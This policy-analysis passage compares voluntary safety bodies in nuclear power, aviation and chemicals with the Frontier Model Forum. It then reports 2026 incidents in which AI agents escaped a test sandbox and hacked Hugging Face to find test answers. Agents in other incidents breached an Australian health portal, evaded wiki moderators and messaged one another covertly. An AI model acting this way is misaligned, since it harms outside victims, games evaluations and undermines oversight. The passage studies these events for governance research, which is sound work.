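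Some of the companies' reasons are financial. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work for the NRC, said that these businesses question anything that does not contribute directly to profit, and that newcomers have not seen INPO's benefits for themselves. Other reasons concern how well INPO suits the newcomers. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, but many newcomers plan small reactors with different coolants, and some are years from generating electricity.

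An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the company knew how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. Meanwhile, Aalo would keep using best practices from INPO and other sources. That is reasonable for a company without a commercial plant, but a free rider would do the same. Of the others, Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme within the year, Last Energy and Deep Fission left the possibility open, and the remaining four gave no answer.

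Place told Gallier that developers understandably want to protect their designs, and that INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements so that it could talk to them. By April it had signed agreements with seven companies outside the supplier programme and begun talks with five more. INPO has also set up a committee where newcomers can say what they need and influence how it works with them. Place argues that an accident at any plant, including a newcomer's, would hurt the whole industry, and that good practice saves money. He also points out that INPO has already helped a new type of reactor start up in China.

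The pressures that kept the older utilities in INPO are weaker for these developers. A developer that seeks an ordinary NRC licence has to meet the NRC's training rule, which gives it a reason to deal with INPO. The pilot lets a company put this off, and Place admitted that INPO's role in the pilot was unclear. Insurers may apply pressure later, since they use INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

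The NRC plans fewer inspections. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, which he credits largely to INPO. That argument is sound only for companies that take part in INPO. In March the Energy Department announced it would expand the pilot (Nuclear News, *Power & Operations*, 2026).

INPO has since accepted one new operating member, TerraPower, which announced the news on 21 July 2026. TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026) calls it the first advanced nuclear company to join in that capacity. However, TerraPower was not one of the nine in the pilot, and it was already in the supplier programme. It is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming under an NRC construction permit and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). The old incentives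 still work for companies that take this NRC route, so TerraPower's decision is good news for INPO but little evidence of what companies that can avoid the route for now will do.

### Aviation

Airlines compete for passengers far more directly than utilities competed for customers in 1979, but they still share safety information through bodies in which the government takes part.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team dates from the late 1990s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, runs it jointly with airlines, manufacturers and unions. The team studies accident and flight data, works out what causes accidents, and agrees on changes in equipment, training or procedure that its members adopt voluntarily. It set out to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and the FAA reports a fall of 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA attributes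 part of the fall to new aircraft and new regulations.

US airlines kept getting safer, with 24 fatal accidents between 2000 and 2010 and five between 2011 and 2021, according to Aviation Week's *Advancing The Safety Of All Who Fly*. But flying had been getting safer long before the team existed. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were by then flying at least ten times as much. As with INPO, nobody can say how much of the later progress would have happened without the team.

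Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has let pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA pays for the system and promises not to use the reports as evidence against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. NASA has received well over a million reports.

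This protection is a selective benefit for individuals, so the system doesn't depend on public spirit. Only a regulator could offer it, because only a regulator can waive its own penalties. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) explains that airlines must also run their own non-punitive reporting systems as part of safety management, with employees free to choose whether to report.

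Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years. The helicopter route had stayed open even though this data was available before the collision.

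### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, accident statistics and case histories. From these lessons they derived two recommendations for national regulators and five for industry consortia, including the FMF and the US government's AI safety consortium. They argue that voluntary bodies can do important work on AI safety because these bodies draw on the companies' expertise and resources.

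Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which consortia had been key to making people safer. We can learn from such cases how a voluntary body succeeds, but not how often. The oil spill commission described two voluntary schemes that failed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". American electricity companies also persuaded the government to accept a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

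The commission still recommended a body like INPO for offshore oil, provided it was independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. But the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the institute.

AI developers have one advantage over the utilities, which is that a free rider is easier to spot among the FMF's six members than among INPO's 26. But having so few members also makes anonymity harder to preserve. INPO can remove a plant's name from a report because the plant might be any of dozens. If the FMF did the same for a company, the other members could often guess whose model had failed. INPO also covered every operator in its country, while the FMF does not include every AI developer.

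The pace of change in AI is a greater difficulty. INPO can inspect a plant every two years because the plant will be much the same at the next visit, while an AI company may replace its leading model several times in that time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls audits before release a "moving target" for this reason. Nuclear and aviation engineers must also demonstrate very high reliability before they build anything, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), and their regulators developed along with the technology. An AI body would have to inspect more often, or look at how a company makes its decisions instead of at each model. INPO already reviews management as well as equipment.

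Peer inspection would put trade secrets at greater risk in AI than it did among the nuclear utilities, which could let a visitor from another company into the control room without losing customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Google DeepMind might learn things worth billions of dollars. The oil industry raised the same objection to INPO's model. Nuclear start-ups resemble AI companies more than the old utilities do, and INPO has needed confidentiality agreements just to begin talking to them. The objection applies less to incident reports, since competitors in aviation can share accident data without opening their design offices to one another.

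Nuclear operators also agree on much of what they are trying to avoid. They can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses, and an operator would struggle to defend a plant that does badly on both. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, people disagree far more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. A member that received a poor rating from an AI body could plausibly reply that the test was wrong. AI companies also have fewer disasters to learn from. Civil aviation accidents have killed about 185,000 people, according to *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, and investigators have had decades to study the causes.

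The largest difference between these industries and AI is the regulator. INPO's disapproval mattered at Peach Bottom because the NRC could keep the plant shut, and pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because the FAA could otherwise punish them. Developers need no federal licence to release a frontier model in the United States, so an AI body could not threaten a member with losing one or offer it protection from a penalty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes scholars who look to nuclear power and aviation for models of regulatory agencies, liability law and accident investigation. Most of what they want to borrow is compulsory in those industries. Trout thinks the FMF could be the beginning of something like INPO but has "a very long way to go".

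## Statistical studies: the chemical industry's voluntary programme

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary safety and environmental programme, in 1989. A year later, fewer than one chemical firm in ten took part, so researchers had many nonmembers to compare with members, unlike with INPO. Because both groups had to report their toxic emissions to the government, researchers could check which became cleaner.

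### What members promised

On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster hurt other chemical companies too. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes a vice president of Dow Chemical who realised that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from another's accident. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

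Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and government saw as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output. Each had to adopt the Responsible Care programme to stay in the association. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 management practices covering emergencies, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution and customers' use of products.

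The codes specified what companies should do but not what they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste but set no amount. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

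According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had nevertheless adopted versions of Responsible Care by 2000, and other industries had copied it.

### Who joined and who improved

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a register of factories' toxic emissions that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has kept since 1987. They studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 member firms in the sample in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Most members were large, and together they owned about a third of the plants.

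Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A plant's emissions for the year were

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

where each e is the number of pounds of one chemical released and each w is that chemical's weight. They took the weights from the EPA's thresholds for reporting accidental spills. The threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol. One pound of the former therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the latter.

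Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a typical plant of the same size in the same sector would have emitted that year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. A plant improved on this measure only if its emissions fell relative to those of its peers.

King and Lenox found that the firms that joined tended to be larger, more concentrated in chemicals and better known, as measured by whether business students recognised their names. This fits Olson's theory, since these firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members were also dirtier than nonmembers. King and Lenox estimated that a firm with an otherwise 10% chance of membership in 1990 would have had about a 14% chance if its plants were one standard deviation dirtier than their peers. If it worked in sectors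 that were one standard deviation dirtier, its chance would have been about 22%.

Joining the programme did not appear to make firms cleaner. The table shows the yearly improvement in members' scores minus that in nonmembers' scores, so a negative number means that members improved more slowly.

| | Members compared with nonmembers | Each firm or plant compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 | −0.070 |
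| Plants | −0.021 | −0.009 |

The estimates in the first column are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. But members may have differed from nonmembers in ways King and Lenox could not measure. For example, if members reported their emissions more carefully, they would have looked dirtier than they were.

The estimates in the second column compare the same firm or plant inside and outside the programme, which removes any such difference that stayed constant over time. Neither estimate is significant. This test has little power because it relies on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox therefore showed fairly convincingly that the programme brought no large improvement, but they did not show that it made members worse.

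The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that pointed only to its members' falling emissions could have claimed success. But after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among nonmembers and only about two among members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have done more to improve nonmembers' performance, by drawing critics' attention to them.

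### Adverse selection and the power to expel

People who expect to be ill are the most eager to buy health insurance. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can also affect a voluntary programme, because the companies with the worst records may have the most to gain from the programme's good reputation.

Suppose membership is worth $4 million to a clean company and $10 million to a dirty one, because the dirty one faces more protests and lawsuits. Following the codes would cost the clean company $2 million and the dirty one $15 million. If the association checks compliance, only the clean company joins. If it doesn't, the dirty company joins too, changes nothing and gains the full $10 million. Outsiders can then learn little about a company from its membership. Over time the association's good name may lose its value and the clean company may leave, although King and Lenox found no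 sign that clean companies were leaving Responsible Care.

Membership can also weaken a company's efforts to reduce pollution. A company has less reason to spend money on them if the programme's name protects it from critics.

In 2003, Lenox and Nash looked for adverse selection in four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox summarised the results in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003). Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

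This is what the theory predicts, but it is based on only four programmes. Having data on thousands of firms makes the estimates of who joined more precise, but it doesn't explain why one programme attracted cleaner firms than another, because the industries also differed in other ways. Lenox presented expulsion only as a likely explanation.

Expulsion also affects only members, so a company that never joined has nothing to lose by ignoring the rules. A strict programme may have more firms outside it, because those that would fail its checks stay away. Better compliance among members would then only partly serve a body that wants to make the whole industry safer.

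### A different method, and a different outcome

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought King and Lenox's evidence was inconclusive. King and Lenox had estimated plants' size in earlier years from the plants' own reports of yearly changes in production, which were unreliable. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Comparing members with nonmembers would also make the programme look too bad if firms joined because they were finding it hard to cut pollution, and too good if they joined because they were about to cut it anyway.

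Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by using the fact that a company joins as a whole, while each of its plants has its own emissions. Suppose local pressure on a plant in New Jersey gives Dow a reason to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then enters too, for a reason unrelated to its own pollution. Using only differences in membership that arise this way, researchers can estimate the programme's effect without mistaking a plant's existing problems for a result of joining. The method assumes that pressure in New Jersey does not affect Louisiana in any other way. It would fail if, for example, Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and used it at both plants.

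Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so this is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft of the paper, with a smaller sample, found no significant average effect. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

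The same two researchers found better results for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

This estimate depends heavily on the method. In the raw data, members had more accidents than nonmembers, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that the estimated reduction appears only because the model predicts that members would have had 4.31 without the programme. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually prefer. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar nonmembers,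 they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate.

If members did cut accidents but not pollution, the likely reason is cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company can prevent many accidents by having its managers focus more on safety, which also saves it money on insurance and legal claims. Workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Responsible Care may have helped focus managers on safety, because chief executives had to sign the annual reports and faced questions from their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often meant buying new equipment, and no regulation required this for several of the chemicals. A voluntary programme may therefore work best at reminding companies to take steps that already save them money.

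### Protecting the industry's name

Responsible Care survived, even though free riding should eventually drive firms out of a programme like this and cause it to collapse, a danger Lenox discussed in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006). Barnett and King looked for a benefit other than cleaner plants and found one in the stock market.

They collected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal itself, and followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each firm and day, they calculated

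abnormal return = R − (a + bM)

where R is the return on the firm's shares and M is the return on the whole market. The numbers a and b describe how the shares had moved with the market over the previous 254 days. Barnett and King then added up the abnormal returns over the five days after each accident. A negative total for a firm that had no part in the accident suggests that investors held the accident against it too.

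Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. After the programme began, the loss was negligible. The 0.3% figure is the least certain, because only about 4% of the observations predate Bhopal.

The improvement came mainly because accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. Nonmembers benefited as much as members, so the programme supplied a public good for chemical companies despite the free riders.

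Barnett and King attribute the change to members' better communication with the public. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency help line. People who already knew what a plant did, and what could go wrong there, may have been less alarmed by an accident. But Barnett and King did not measure this communication. They checked whether memories of Bhopal had faded, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. Even so, anything else that calmed investors around 1990 could have produced a similar pattern.

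King and Lenox had already explained how an industry body can protect its members' reputation without improving their conduct. Fishermen who agree to protect a fishery must leave fish in the water, because they depend on the fish. Chemical companies came together because they were losing the public's trust, which an association can win back by changing what people think while its members pollute as before. The studies of pollution and share prices suggest that this is roughly what happened. Investors in the accident study may have been calmer partly because members' plants really were safer, but the programme has no such defence on pollution.

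### Outside certification

The association has since made the programme stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie, who defended the programme, did not dispute what had happened under the old codes, but replied that a modern management system had replaced them and that a new compulsory security programme included outside verification. Barnett and King reported that the programme's leadership changed, partly because of research showing that the programme had not reduced pollution, and that the association disciplined some members. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King and Lenox's work directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

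From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The fixed date lets researchers compare how accidents or emissions changed among members and nonmembers before and after 2005. But the association had by then also replaced the codes and added the security rules, so the effect of certification is hard to separate from that of the other reforms.

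The studies of the 1990s also leave open whether outside checks would have made the programme succeed. They show only that it failed to cut pollution without them, which is a good reason to distrust similar programmes. Much depends on what the certifier examines, because a company can have an excellent system for managing waste and still release as much of it as before.

### Why nobody can yet repeat these studies for AI

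The Toxic Release Inventory made this research possible. It covered members and nonmembers, used the same units for everyone and began two years before Responsible Care. Its serious weakness was that companies reported their own emissions, so if the programme changed how carefully members counted, it could have changed the figures without changing the pollution. The inventory also contains little information about rare disasters, which had originally frightened the public.

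AI safety has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to pounds of arsenic. A count of harmful incidents would partly reflect how hard each company looks for them, so a developer that improved its monitoring might appear to become more dangerous. Scores on safety tests depend on which test a company uses and how the company runs it. Researchers would also have to decide how to weigh different harms, such as a leak of private data and useful advice on making a pathogen. King and Lenox could use the EPA's existing spill thresholds to weigh different chemicals.

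Even with a good measure, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) would be hard to study in this way. It has far fewer members than Responsible Care had, and it selects them partly for their commitment to safety, so they probably differed from other developers before they joined. A fair test would need comparable figures on how members and nonmembers were doing before the FMF began, and no regulator was collecting them then.

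## The record in AI: sharing information about threats and incidents

AI has no official inventory of incidents like the one that let researchers compare chemical plants. The evidence on monitoring comes instead from the Frontier Model Forum's descriptions of its own work and from a series of incidents in 2026 involving AI agents. An agent is a model that does a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Several agents entered computer systems without permission.

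### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 briefing, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) complained that people confuse three activities. Information sharing means that companies, researchers and governments continuously tell one another what they have learned, ideally before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, which falls mainly to the developer's engineers and lawyers.

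Suppose a company discovers a way around its model's safeguards. If it warns its rivals, it is sharing information. If a criminal then uses the method to do serious harm, the company may have to report this to a government. The company's response will include blocking the criminal's account and repairing the safeguard.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has taken on only information sharing. In slides for a government workshop two days after the briefing, it said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It would therefore be unfair to blame the FMF when a company is slow to notify a government. But the FMF also holds that voluntary channels are better for reporting near misses and early warning signs, and some of the 2026 incidents began with signs or near misses of this kind.

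### The agreement of March 2025

The FMF spent about a year working out the terms with its members' experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the members signed, and the agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards or security, such as jailbreaks and tampered training data
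- threats, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, and the people behind them
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously

The last of these is probably the hardest to share. A company that warns its rivals about a dangerous new ability in an unreleased model also tells them how far its research has got.

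Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The briefing lists nine permitted uses, including fixing members' own weaknesses, designing tests, preparing for incidents and training a model to close a known safety gap. Such a limit is harder to apply to ideas than to files. If a company learns that a rival's model can do something new, that knowledge may influence what it builds next, even if nobody there copies anything.

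The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell one another. It kept the scope narrow so that the exchange would connect the teams who fix these problems without overwhelming them with warnings they could not use.

The FMF's published descriptions include no requirement that members send warnings, even as a condition of receiving them, so the exchange has no visible safeguard against free riding by members. The other five members would probably notice a company that never contributed, but they would have more trouble noticing one that sent minor warnings and withheld the most serious ones.

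### The results that the FMF reports

Early on, the FMF arranged briefings on work that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the FMF made sure that researchers at the other companies knew about them. This may have saved some time, but it didn't require any company to reveal anything it wanted to keep private.

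In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had used its exchange to share security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It said it had also used the exchange to build sets of test questions and to draft guidance on "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could come from a scientist or an attacker. The FMF said it would invite other developers to join. In May it called the first year's results promising, but the exchange was still a pilot among six developers.

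None of these documents gives the number of warnings, how many members sent them or how long recipients took to act. The FMF has not said whether any member ever declined to share something, and it has published no outside review. It could safely release some of this information. For example, it could publish a yearly total of warnings without describing any attack, just as NASA can disclose how many confidential aviation reports it has received without identifying any pilot.

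By June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page listed three updates: the announcement, the February report and the May briefing. The FMF had promised to share more lessons over the coming months. It then published a jailbreak rating scale in November, which is a tool for describing flaws, but it does not appear to have published an account of the exchange's second year.

The best outside evidence that members use the exchange concerns a threat to their profits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation", in which competitors train a new model on a stronger model's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while the FMF declined to comment. Unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions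 of dollars in profit a year, by one official US estimate.

There is a safety argument for this work, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies would want to stop the copying even if every copy were safe. Their cooperation shows that the channel works when sharing is profitable, but it is little evidence that they would share information that would hurt them. Even with this incentive, people familiar with the matter said the companies were limiting what they shared because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

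### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had confined the models to an isolated environment and reduced their safeguards for the test. Agents escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

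Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), it said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff traced the attack to their own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records that the company notified Hugging Face and disclosed its part on 21 July.

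OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, but it could have known much sooner. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what those signs meant. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

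The signs in May were the kind of information the FMF's exchange exists to share, since autonomy is one of its capabilities of concern. If OpenAI had passed them on, other members could have checked their own test environments. But a company can only share a warning if it recognises it as one, and the people at OpenAI who most needed this information did not have it.

Nobody outside the FMF can tell whether OpenAI warned the other members in May or in July. In its August account, OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident, but it does not mention the FMF. The exchange is confidential, so this omission does not prove that members heard nothing. In any case, Hugging Face could not have received a warning through the exchange because it is not a member.

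Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the FBI would not say whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities, and neither OpenAI nor the White House had answered The National's questions about it. METR and Redwood Research published an independent report in August, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had set the terms of their review. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

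### The Australian health portal

The most severe test of notification was a breach a month earlier, which did little damage. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, but the agent did access aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, some of which were not public.

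The Australian government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to set out who knew what and when. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
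| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's digital intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

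OpenAI sent its notice to an address that anyone can use to report a security flaw. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this unacceptable and said the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the four weeks between discovery and notice validating and investigating the facts.

The company was responsible for most of the delay, but the government was responsible for the last fourteen days. Its officials also wanted to control the news. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The Australian government had not detected the intrusion itself, and might still not know about it if OpenAI had not searched billions of its agents' past runs and decided to send the email.

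Information Age's account of the days up to 19 September does not mention the FMF. The FMF had no agreed way to share information with governments, because it was still only planning to explore doing so. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister describing the impact as relatively minor, so the case shows how the channels worked when the stakes were low. If the agent had taken patient records, the 83 days could have seriously harmed patients.

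### Incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI did not disclose everything it knew. From mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, according to researchers cited in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after the wiki received visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out and intervened.

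The public learned of this in September from the researchers and from Reuters, which reported that OpenAI officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. That classification is defensible, though the wiki's moderators, who had to clean up thousands of pages, might have classified it differently.

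Independent researchers later identified more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages or shared data (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public software library, only after others had reported it.

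In Canada, too, the warning came from outside the company. Transluce, a research laboratory, found that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the national archives on 28 May and 9 June. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. OpenAI later briefed Canadian officials.

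Three of the FMF's other five members have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed that on 18 July one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents entered outside systems, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organisations during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute.

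The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to the list of companies with incidents, and notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all reported theirs months after they happened. Several FMF members therefore had the same problem in the same year, which is when a shared warning is most useful. Moonshot had the problem too, but was not entitled to a warning because it is not an FMF member.

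These cases do not show how often agents misbehave. Nor do they show that OpenAI's agents are the worst, because OpenAI searched its records on a very large scale and attracted more outside investigators than its rivals did.

On 16 September OpenAI announced a system for disclosing "misalignment", its term for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the timetable as six business days for simple cases, twelve for those that need a little investigation, and no fixed limit for complex ones. OpenAI published six reports at once, the earliest about an event in October 2025. The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. A member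 of the responsible minister's staff in Canberra read about the timetable and asked whether it applied to Australia's case.

OpenAI justified the system by pointing out that the industry had no framework with explicit standards for such disclosures. OpenAI was right, which reflects poorly on the FMF. OpenAI had helped found the FMF three years earlier, with best practices as one of its main tasks, and the exchange already covered model autonomy. Yet when the incidents occurred, each company still had to decide for itself what to disclose and when.

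### Public incident databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The monitor covers developers whether or not they belong to an industry body. But it is built from news coverage, so it can record an incident only after somebody else has made it public.

The Hugging Face breach, for example, appears in at least three OECD entries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from 21 July, reported that no customer data was stolen. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) mentioned that data had been removed and four other platforms affected. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) followed in August, when OpenAI paused some of its work. AI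 wrote all three summaries, and the reason given for the August entry's classification refers to what "the article" mentions.

The monitor is therefore useful for following press coverage but a poor guide to how many incidents occur. A researcher who counted its entries could mistake one widely reported breach for three, and would have found nothing about the Medicare portal all summer.

Companies and victims also publish their own records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* lists incidents that affected outsiders, month by month. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October in which agents probed the group's website and impersonated its staff while another company was evaluating them. It reports that the agents reached no private data. A victim has no reason to protect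 the developer's reputation, so its account is a good check on the developer's. But a victim has to notice an intrusion to report it, and Services Australia did not notice the one it suffered.

### Reporting duties in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours. Those limits are far shorter than the 83 days Australia waited, but they apply only to a narrow class of events.

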